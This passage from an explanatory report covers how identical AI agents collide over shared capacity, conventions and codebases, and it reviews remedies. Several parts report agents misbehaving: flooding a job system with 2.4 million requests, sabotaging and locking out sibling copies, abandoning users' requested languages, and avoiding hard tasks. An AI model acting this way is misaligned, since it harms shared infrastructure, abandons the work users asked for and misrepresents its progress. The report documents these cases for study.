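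In the main test, nine agents had one round left to choose between resources A and B, and each saw a record showing that A had recently recovered from a failure. The group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. If each agent independently chose A with the best probability, 74 percent, the group would complete 7.40 jobs on average. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every valid request to A, so B was mostly unused and they completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to B and averaged 4.88 jobs.

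Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari then added a number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. Either all nine agents in a group got the same number or each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
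| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

This is the clearest evidence that correlation itself wastes capacity. The two numbered conditions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently, and Sol chose A about 73 percent of the time in both. Only the agreement within groups changed. The remedy is unreliable, though, because the numbers had little effect on Luna's and Haiku's choices.

Telling copies about one another was no more reliable. When Ezaki and colleagues told the agents that nine of them were competing, Haiku still always chose A, and Luna's choices shifted in opposite directions depending on the report's layout. In an earlier route-choice experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), warning agents that other drivers might follow the same advice also failed to relieve congestion, because the agents all reacted similarly.

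Choosing alike does no harm if the resource has room for everyone. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents could try again in a second round, Haiku's copies still all chose A but completed as many jobs as possible.

Copies can also approach the right number if their contexts become different over time. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, put 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. Each copy had its own position and memory and could talk to those nearby. In all ten runs, the number inside settled slightly above 12. Nobody had told the copies to avoid crowding, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they could have avoided it if they had been trying.

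### Do more capable models cause more overload?

Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language model agents play a version of the bar problem with a capacity of one or two. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the group size and the capacity, saw attendance for the last five to ten rounds, and could not communicate. An agent won a point for going when there was room or for staying away when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. Most agents also had a personality, such as "optimist" or "risk-averse".

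With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent had tried to use the resource with probability 0.5, so that average demand matched capacity, the rate would have been 31 percent.

Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models reason more alike and so act together more often, but independent agents would produce the same overload rates if each larger model tried to use the resource 74 percent of the time and each smaller one 64 percent. In groups of three with matching personalities, the measured correlations between members' choices were generally low even where overload was severe. When the resource could serve only one agent, groups of optimists overloaded it in 89 percent of rounds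 and risk-averse groups in 25 percent. These groups differed mainly in how often their members wanted to use the resource.

The 31 percent benchmark is also demanding, because the scoring did not reward agents for protecting the resource. In the Nash equilibrium where all four agents use the same strategy, each goes about 65 percent of the time and they overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models were close to this equilibrium, and the larger ones went more often than that. But Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the experiments comparing model sizes may also have differed in personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, and they report no confidence intervals. The results are therefore weak evidence that capability makes overload worse.

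### Seven small models

A follow-up, Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (March 2026), had seven agents share a resource with a capacity of one to six. The agents ran on six very small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters.

The models did not reason about the resource. Each read a string of digits showing recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and gave a probability for each possible next digit. Ordinary software added up the probabilities of all the numbers within capacity, which gave the model's estimate, f, that there would be room. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

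d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

where d is the agent's disposition. An agent with a d of 1 follows the forecast and one with a d of 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five kinds of group.

| Group | Models | Does the disposition change? | Source of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical | Yes, by trial and error | Calculation |
| 3 | Different | No | Experiment |
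| 4 | Different | Yes, by trial and error | Experiment |
| 5 | Different | Yes, and agents join others with similar dispositions | Experiment |

When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, group 1 overloaded the resource least and group 2 most. When capacity was more than about 60 percent of the number of agents, groups 4 and 5 almost never overloaded it. The ability to join others reduced overload when capacity was scarce and increased it when capacity was plentiful. Johnson explains that the agents typically split into two opposing blocs of three agents each, plus one loner. This split kept all seven from using the resource at once, but also kept them from spreading out evenly.

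Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software. The experiment doesn't support that advice, because no identical models took part in it. Group 1 is a calculation for agents that each flip an independent coin, weighted so that average demand equals capacity. With a capacity of one, such agents would overload the resource in 26 percent of rounds. To do as well, real copies would need to know the capacity and the group size, and to randomise correctly. The comparison shows only that agents flipping a well-chosen coin can do better than agents that learn from a shared history.

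The finding that some agents "profit" when capacity is scarce can also mislead, because staying away from an overloaded resource counted as a win. With a capacity of one, group 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, while agents that followed their forecasts won 84 percent of the time. Most of these wins went to agents that stayed away and got none of the resource.

Johnson argues that small models are realistic for devices such as cars at a junction, which may have to decide without a reliable internet connection. The results may apply to devices that use a forecast in this way. We can infer little from them about current language model agents, which can read instructions, work out how many others are competing and follow a rule. Johnson uses "more intelligence" to mean extra software around the same small models, so the experiment did not test whether more capable models do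 worse.

### Flooding a job queue

Anthropic observed overload on a much larger scale when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that sent the system job requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent had a reason to ask often, because a place could open at any moment and go to whoever asked next. But once they all asked 30 times a second, none had an advantage. They would all have been better off if they had slowed down together, so the flood of requests resembled the simultaneous defection in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma more than a clash over a name. Agents on different models, or people, might have done the same.

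Anthropic does not report how many agents took part, how long the run lasted or how many jobs the system could have handled. The flood clearly wasted requests, but it is unclear how many fewer jobs the system completed as a result.

### Remedies for limited capacity

Remedies differ in how much they depend on a central party.

| Remedy | How it limits demand | Role of a central party |
|---|---|---|
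| Random thinning | Each agent goes only if its own random number is below a cutoff | None, if agents know the capacity and roughly how many they are |
| Quotas | Each agent has a fixed share or fixed turns | Sets the shares, and may enforce them |
| Prices | Using the resource costs more when demand is high | Collects bids and sets the price |
| Admission control | A gatekeeper accepts only as many requests as the resource can serve | Decides on every request |

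Random thinning, in which each agent independently decides at random whether to use the resource, needs some spare capacity to avoid frequent overload. If 100 agents share 60 places and each tries to use one with probability 0.6, they exceed capacity 46 percent of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 2 percent but leaves ten places empty on average. Larger groups can leave a smaller share of places empty for the same risk of overload. With 10,000 agents and 6,000 places, a probability of 0.59 keeps the risk at 2 percent and fills 98 percent of the places on average.

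The random numbers should come from ordinary software. In the participation experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private random number. In all 768 answers, the three models tested took part if the number was below a third and stayed out otherwise. The rule should also give every agent a definite choice. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues first told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and let the rest choose freely. This raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of Luna's free agents also chose B. When the rule also assigned the rest to A, Sol and Haiku followed it perfectly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs.

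An agent whose number means it should stay away may do better by going anyway, as in the Platonia dilemma, so the scaffolding may have to enforce the result.

Quotas can eliminate the variation. Suppose 100 agents are numbered from 0 to 99. Each day, every agent adds the date to its number, divides the sum by five and goes if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Exactly 60 go each day, and each agent goes three days in every five. One agent's presence makes the others' slightly less likely, so the correlation in the variance formula is −1/99, the lowest possible for 100 agents. However, a place stays empty if the agent assigned to it doesn't need it that day.

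A quota can also limit how often agents send requests. If each agent in Anthropic's experiment had made one request a minute instead of 30 a second, traffic would have fallen by a factor of 1,800. The server would need to enforce the limit, since any agent that exceeded it would be more likely to get the next free place.

Prices suit resources that agents can divide into shares of any size. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested language model agents in the Kelly mechanism, in which each agent submits a bid and gets a share of capacity proportional to that bid. The price per unit is the total of all bids divided by the capacity. Selfish bidding can lower the total value that agents get from the resource, but never below three-quarters of the maximum.

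Identical copies don't overload the resource under this mechanism. If 20 copies bid the same amount for a server that handles 100 requests a second, each gets five requests a second. A price works less well when agents compete for places that can't be divided, such as a seat at the bar. Copies with the same context would be willing to pay the same amount, so a price high enough to deter one would deter them all. A price can deter some copies and not others only if their needs differ, for example because one has an urgent deadline.

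Admission control protects the resource even if every agent behaves badly, but it doesn't ensure that agents use all the capacity. In the experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, both servers rejected requests beyond their limits, yet B stood idle while A turned agents away. A gatekeeper in charge of both servers could prevent this by assigning each job to a server with a free place and updating the count before assigning the next. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari suggest using a coordinating AI for this and comparing it with a simple scheduling program, but have not yet tested either.

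Rejected agents can space out their retries with exponential backoff. A gatekeeper can prevent most retries by keeping a waiting list and notifying each agent when its turn comes.

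## Do copies that can see each other's choices spread out?

When no gatekeeper is available, copies could be allowed to watch or talk to one another. An agent that can see which names, tasks or servers the others have taken could use that information either to avoid those choices or to copy them. In experiments, groups of language model agents have mostly made the same choices as one another, though in most of these experiments the agents either gained by matching or had nothing to compete for.

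### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group without a leader settles on a convention, such as a word for a new object. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play it.

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
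3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50.
4. Each agent learns what the other chose and keeps a record of its last five games. The software then picks another pair.

Populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter, although the prompt describes a game with one partner and never mentions a population, and nothing rewards the group as a whole for agreeing. All but the oldest model settled by the 15th round of pairings across the population. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

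The agents' early choices show how this happens. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 responded to their first game as follows.

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Q | 0.3% |
| M | M | 99% |
| Q | M | 95% |
| M | Q | 0.5% |

In every row, the agent nearly always chose whatever its partner had just chosen. That is reasonable when the aim is to match, but if the agents were competing for a scarce resource, each would choose the option it had just seen another agent take.

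Copying also fails if both agents do it at once. If the same two agents met again after a mismatch, they would usually swap letters and mismatch again. The random pairings prevent this by giving each agent new partners.

A population can also favour one letter when its members, tested alone, do not. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. But after two mismatches in which an agent had played each letter once and seen each letter once, it chose M either 55 or 85 percent of the time, depending on the order. An agent that treated the letters equally would have averaged 50 percent across the two orders. This bias makes M more common, so more agents succeed with M and keep using it.

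Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the simulation's rules favour a word once it has produced a match, and that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They showed the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, reply that every model they asked believed it had a single partner. If agents kept their first successful letter, different pairs would stay on different letters and the population would never agree.

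The populations converged whichever explanation is right. But the objection limits how far the result applies to scarce resources, because a model that recognises a matching game and plays it well might behave differently if it lost points for matching.

### Larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how population size changes the outcome, using four models and 11 pairs of words. To simulate thousands of agents with less compute, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used ordinary software to draw choices from those probabilities.

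Playing the game could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, yet Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his". An operator therefore can't reliably predict which option a group will crowd onto by testing one copy.

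When copies choose between two words, a small group can settle on either one because a few early chance choices spread quickly. Chance matters less as the group grows. In one example, Flint and colleagues had populations of GPT-4o copies choose between "White" and "African". As they increased the population size in steps, the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and 100 percent.

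This also makes separate groups more likely to collide with each other. If two teams of copies each settle on one of two names, and each picks the favourite 63 percent of the time, they match 53 percent of the time. If each picks the favourite 98 percent of the time, they match 96 percent of the time.

Flint and colleagues explain the loss of randomness with an equation for very large populations:

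dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The first term covers agents that leave this state when they play another game, and the second covers agents that enter it. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the first agent ends the game in state k. The equation contains no random draws, so a very large population that starts with empty memories always follows the same path.

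The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama populations were an exception on two of the word pairs, where they did not always agree. Group size still had an effect when agents could give short reasons for their choices.

### Following the majority

In August 2026 several outlets reported that up to 1,000 agents had agreed without being told to (e.g. Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The research behind these reports first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024).

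Each simulation starts with half the agents supporting one meaningless option and half supporting another. The software repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of every other agent's current choice, and prompts it to choose one of the two options. The agents have no memory, get no reward and aren't shown their own previous choice.

Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority. If m is the share of agents supporting option A minus the share supporting option B, the chance that an agent chooses A is approximately

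P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. The table shows the chance of choosing A for several values.

| Majority force β | 60% support A | 90% support A | All support A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 83% | 88% |
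| 2 | 69% | 96% | 98.2% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

When β is 1 or less, the group stays split. Above 1, one option gains a lasting majority, but full agreement requires a stronger pull in a larger group. When everyone supports A, an agent still chooses B with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, that amounts to fewer than one defection per round, on average, if β is above about

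½ ln N

This threshold rises from 1.7 for 30 agents to 3.5 for 1,000, while for most models β falls as the group grows. The critical group size is the size at which β drops to the threshold. Beyond it, the time to reach full agreement grows exponentially.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated a critical size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. More capable models generally had larger critical sizes, but all these models date from 2024 or earlier. The estimates for the largest groups rest on few simulations, with only one full run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

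Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 did not substantially change how agents followed the majority. Larger groups of weaker models stayed divided, but only because their members followed the majority less reliably. Nothing adjusted the size of each side to fit any capacity limit.

Agents that exchange arguments show a similar pull. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents discussing mathematics questions and political statements, and found that attraction between agents outweighed repulsion. On the mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer had the strongest pull, and communication made the groups more accurate. Agents choosing which task to take, however, have no single correct answer for them all to adopt.

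### Long conversations stay in a narrow range

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents drift apart if they talk for long enough. They had three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or reward. They ran three of these conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

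The researchers compared the embeddings of each ten-round stretch with those of the first ten rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where it started. The average cosine distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.19, where 0 means no change. The distance was 0.14 higher for discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length. Separate conversations between copies of the same model also remained fairly similar to one another.

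Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, such as removing the agents' memory, asking for diversity, using up to ten agents and injecting random text every 30 rounds. None reliably restored a wider range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made Phi-4's vocabulary 36 times as large, but the distance between separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02, probably because the text became nonsense, which the embedding model represented in much the same way each time.

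Reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity was the only intervention to significantly increase the differences between conversations. It did so by making each conversation repeat a different string, which was often nonsense. Most of the other comparisons used three conversations per model and setting, so they could have missed modest improvements.

These results are weak evidence that watching other agents makes copies more alike, because a single model talking to itself levelled off in a similar way. Kong and colleagues suggest that the growing context may be the cause. In a small Llama model, they found components that locate earlier sequences in the text and make the model more likely to repeat them. If the same happens in a shared forum, posting a branch name could make other agents more likely to use it, unless they are told that the name is taken.

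### When a taken option is a reason to leave

Seeing others' choices helps copies divide a resource only if they respond to a taken option by choosing a different one. The naming game rewards copies for choosing the same option, and the other experiments above give them no reason to avoid a popular one. These experiments show that copies tend to converge by default, but not that they would ignore a notice that a task was taken. The swarm that duplicated ray tracers and compilers may also have had no reason to avoid duplication, since Anthropic mentions no rule against it.

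Agents that try to avoid one another can still crowd together if they all react at once, as in the El Farol bar problem. In the majority-following formula, a negative β means that agents prefer the less popular option. Suppose 60 of 100 agents are using server A, 40 are using server B, and β is −3. Each agent then has a 23 percent chance of choosing A. If the agents choose one at a time, the numbers soon even out. But if they all choose at once, about 23 pick A in the next round, about 96 pick it in the round after that, and the group keeps swinging between the servers. When agents choose simultaneously, the split stays even only if their avoidance is mild, with β between −1 and 0.

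The copies of GPT-6 Luna that crowded from one server to the other behaved much like this. In *LoopBench*, where the prompt tells agents to choose a different colour from their neighbours, the weaker models, GPT-4.1 and its mini version, also got stuck switching back and forth. In a small trial with three agents in a ring, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro escaped the loop and reached the best possible arrangement within 20 steps. So some models can use what they see to separate, at least in a very small group with clear instructions.

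*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) measured overreaction directly. In the game it used, each player picks a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn either how far the total was from the target or only whether it was too high or too low. If three players' total is 30 too low and each adds 30, they overshoot by 60. They would succeed if each added 10, or if one added 30 and the other two kept their numbers.

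When told the size of the error, groups of people corrected about 77 percent of it on average, while groups of language model agents corrected about 139 percent. People in groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds to hit the target, while the models needed 5.0 to 11.3. In groups of 10 to 17, 19 percent of people kept the same number throughout a game, which left fewer players to adjust, but no agent in any model group did this. These were older models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Maini and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could make a Qwen model switch less often.

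Talking can help if the copies have time to reply to each other before any of them commits. In the dining philosophers test, they had that time with three rounds of messages but not with one round.

Even if every agent avoids the taken names it can see, two agents can still pick the same name if they choose at nearly the same time. Suppose 30 agents each choose a branch name, and a choice takes five seconds to become visible to the others. If they all choose at the same moment, no agent sees another's choice in time, so any of the 435 pairs could collide. If they choose at random moments over ten minutes, only about seven pairs choose within five seconds of each other. An operator could get much of the benefit of visibility by staggering the agents' starts, but would still need an atomic claim to rule out the remaining collisions.

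## What happens when copies share a codebase or a task list?

Git usually gives agents that write software something close to an atomic claim, because it accepts one version of a branch and rejects any that conflicts with it. But it checks for conflicts only when agents share or combine their work, so two copies can spend hours on incompatible changes before either finds out.

### Rejected pushes and merge conflicts

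Each agent normally works on its own copy of the repository. It saves its changes as commits, each recording the commit it was built on, and then pushes them to the shared repository.

Suppose agents A and B both create a branch called "mvp-game-loop", as 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents did. Neither gets an error, because each branch exists only in its creator's copy. A pushes first, and the branch appears in the shared repository. When B pushes, git finds that B's history lacks A's commits. Accepting B's version would drop A's work from the branch, so git rejects the push. B then has three options:

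- Push under another name, which takes seconds.
- Download A's commits, merge them with its own and push again.
- Force the push, which replaces A's version of the branch with B's.

To merge two versions, git compares each with their most recent common ancestor. If only one agent changed a passage, git keeps that change. If agent A changed a limit of 4 players to 8 and agent B changed it to 16, git reports a conflict and marks both versions in the file for whoever is merging to resolve. Git also reports a conflict if one agent edits a file that the other deleted, or if both create a file with the same name but different contents.

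*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) measured how often such conflicts occur in public projects. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, usually the project's main one. From each of about 600 repositories, the researchers took two pull requests that the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, had open at the same time. Of these pairs, 19.8 percent conflicted when merged. If that rate applied independently to every pair, a pull request open alongside ten others would have an 89 percent chance of conflicting with at least one.

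Their full sample also included pairs from different products. Of its conflicts, 58 percent were edits to the same part of a file, 27 percent were an edit against a deletion, and 15 percent were two new files with the same name. The last kind is most like the clash over a branch name. Xu and colleagues did not test pairs of human pull requests, so we can't tell from these figures whether copies conflict more than people do.

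### Why separate working copies only postpone the problem

Many operators give each agent a worktree, which is a separate folder with its own branch. This stops agents from overwriting one another's unfinished files, but it doesn't make their changes compatible. As *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out, each agent's work can look correct on its own branch and break only when the branches are combined.

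Some of these failures produce no merge conflict. Suppose A changes a function to require an extra input, while B, in another file, adds a call to the function without that input. Git merges both changes, but the program no longer works.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of failure with pairs of programming requests. In some pairs, both requests required changes to the same code. In the rest, the two changes had to work together through a shared interface. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. The cost is the price-weighted number of tokens used on the same-code tasks, relative to one agent doing both requests.

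| Arrangement | Same code | Shared interface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two agents, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two agents with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

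A message channel helped little unless each agent also had the other's full request. Letting each agent run the tests for its own request was not enough either. With those tests, two agents unaware of each other succeeded on 38 percent of the same-code tasks, compared with 98 percent for one agent that had all the tests.

Across the parallel arrangements, 58 percent of failures on same-code tasks involved two halves that each passed their own tests but could not be combined. In 53 percent of failures on interface tasks, the halves merged cleanly but had mismatched names, function inputs or data formats.

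Mediratta and colleagues chose requests that were bound to interact, so their results show how much harm a clash does but not how often copies end up working on the same code on their own. Two people given these requests could also clash.

### Abandoned work in the fantasy game swarms

An agent may abandon its own work when that work conflicts with another agent's. Anthropic saw this in the full version of its game-building experiment, which it reported in August 2026. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and each swarm shared a forum and a repository. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

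Anthropic tracked two measures. The merged fraction is the share of pull requests that agents had merged into the main version by the end. Code sharing measures how much agents worked on files that others had also written. If an agent wrote a fraction w of a file, others wrote 1 − w. The agent's score is the average of 1 − w over its files, weighted by w:

code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent scores 0 if it wrote all of every file it touched, and 0.9 if it wrote a tenth of each. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm.

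Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their pull requests, especially in larger swarms. In swarms of 80, the Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus agents opened 980, and they left most of them open. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged a high fraction of its requests and shared a substantial amount of code, though its sharing was high only compared with the other models.

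Low code sharing is not necessarily a fault. Anthropic's product documentation, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, advises users to give each agent different files because two agents editing the same file can overwrite each other. But agents working in separate files can still duplicate each other's work. If two agents each wrote a combat system in their own files and merged both, they would score well on the merged fraction and zero on code sharing, and neither measure would reveal the duplication.

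The prompts made little difference. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for human players. One prompt told agents to form teams and work together, another specified the types of team, such as core programming or play testing, and a third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. Roles may have helped little because many agents in a large swarm would share the same one, and those agents would be as alike as before. Anthropic does not explain why the CEO had little effect.

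### Searching for vulnerabilities

Copies did better at a task that didn't depend on one another's code. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned section of the projects' core code. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview, with tokens per finding calculated from Anthropic's totals.

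| Measure | Swarm with a forum | Agents with assigned areas |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per finding | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Tokens per finding in core code | about 200,000 | about 310,000 |

The swarm found more than 12 times as many vulnerabilities with about four times as many tokens, but about half of its findings were outside the core code, where the other agents had not been told to look. Anthropic considers the two methods roughly comparable in core code. The figure of 200,000 tokens for the swarm's core findings also includes tokens it spent elsewhere, so it probably understates the swarm's efficiency in core code.

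The swarm and the agents with assigned areas had only 12 findings in common, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But those 12 were more than half of the 21 vulnerabilities that the agents with assigned areas found. The swarm missed the other nine, but found 254 that those agents missed.

The swarm continued to find vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so the identical prompts evidently did not keep its agents on the same few targets. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. How much the forum contributed to this is unclear, because Anthropic reports neither results from a swarm without a forum nor the number of duplicate submissions.

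### A compiler and a web browser

Two practitioners' accounts from early 2026 describe longer projects. In Carlini's compiler project, the 16 agents, running on Opus 4.6, wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000.

Agents used files to lock the tasks they claimed, but not the code itself, so merge conflicts were still frequent, though the agents could usually resolve them. Carlini also assigned one agent to combine duplicated code, because the others often reimplemented existing functions.

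The locks could not help when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. Different selections exposed different bugs, so the agents could work in parallel again. Ordinary software made the random selections, so the agents did not have to make different choices themselves.

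Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a similar effort at Cursor, a code editor company. Lin's team first gave all agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Waiting for the lock reduced the output of twenty agents to about what two or three could have done without waiting.

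The team then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes instead. Anthropic's later models may have done something similar when they kept to their own files.

Cursor got better results by separating planners from workers. Lin explains the final design in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A planner divides the project into tasks and can hand part of the project to another planner. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository, without communicating with other workers, and reports back to the planner. Hundreds of agents built a web browser this way over a week, at up to about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that most commits had no merge conflicts, because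 the system divided the work effectively.

Cursor also removed two safeguards that had slowed the agents down. An "integrator" agent, which checked and merged the other agents' work, became a bottleneck. Requiring every commit to be free of errors caused new collisions, because many agents tried to fix the same small error and overwrote one another's changes. The team instead accepted a small, steady error rate and suggests a final round of repairs before release.

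Neither account includes a controlled comparison, and both come from the people who built the systems. They are good evidence that large teams of copies can produce working software, but weaker evidence about which part of the design was responsible for that success.

### Copies with conflicting instructions

Dividing the work cannot resolve a dispute between agents with incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work.

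Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the agents never settled the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest and the losers accepted the winner's language. That ended the conflict, but the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

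This collision shows that contention can escalate when copies respond to it in the same way. Similar choices did not cause the collision itself, since the copies had different goals.

### What the remedies prevent and what they cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lock on each task | Two agents doing the same task at once | Different tasks require changes to the same code | Waiting, especially if agents forget to release locks |
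| Separate working copies | Agents overwriting unfinished files | Changes clash when agents merge them | Late discovery and time spent merging |
| Different files for each agent | Most edits to the same lines | Duplicated features and mismatched interfaces | Somebody has to plan the division |
| Messages | Some overlapping edits | Incompatible designs | More tokens |
| Taking turns | Agents building on different versions | A later agent undoes earlier work | Little or no time saved |

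Locks work best with a record of finished tasks. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) simulated 32 simple programs, rather than language models, choosing tasks from a shared pool. Without coordination, 78 percent of completed work repeated finished tasks. Locks reduced this only to 64 percent, because a program could redo a task after its lock was released. Adding a shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero. Real agents may not keep such a record accurate. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code agents sometimes fail to mark tasks as completed, which blocks any tasks that depend on them.

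Messages help agents avoid editing the same lines more than they help them agree on a design. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that messages reduced merge conflicts for most of the models tested but did not significantly raise success on joint programming tasks. Pairs that began by sending a plan had conflicts 29 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for other pairs. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. The study used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

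Agents can also reserve code before they change it. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested this on 30 pairs of tasks from CooperBench. A model declared in advance which parts of each file an agent would need, and if the declarations overlapped, the agents worked one after the other. Success rose from 23 to 50 percent, but the system made agents take turns in 97 percent of runs, including 93 percent of those in which the tasks did not conflict. Success was also 50 percent when agents always took turns, without the planning step. A more permissive version allowed more parallel work but stopped about half the runs when an agent tried to edit code outside its reservation, and success fell to 22 percent.

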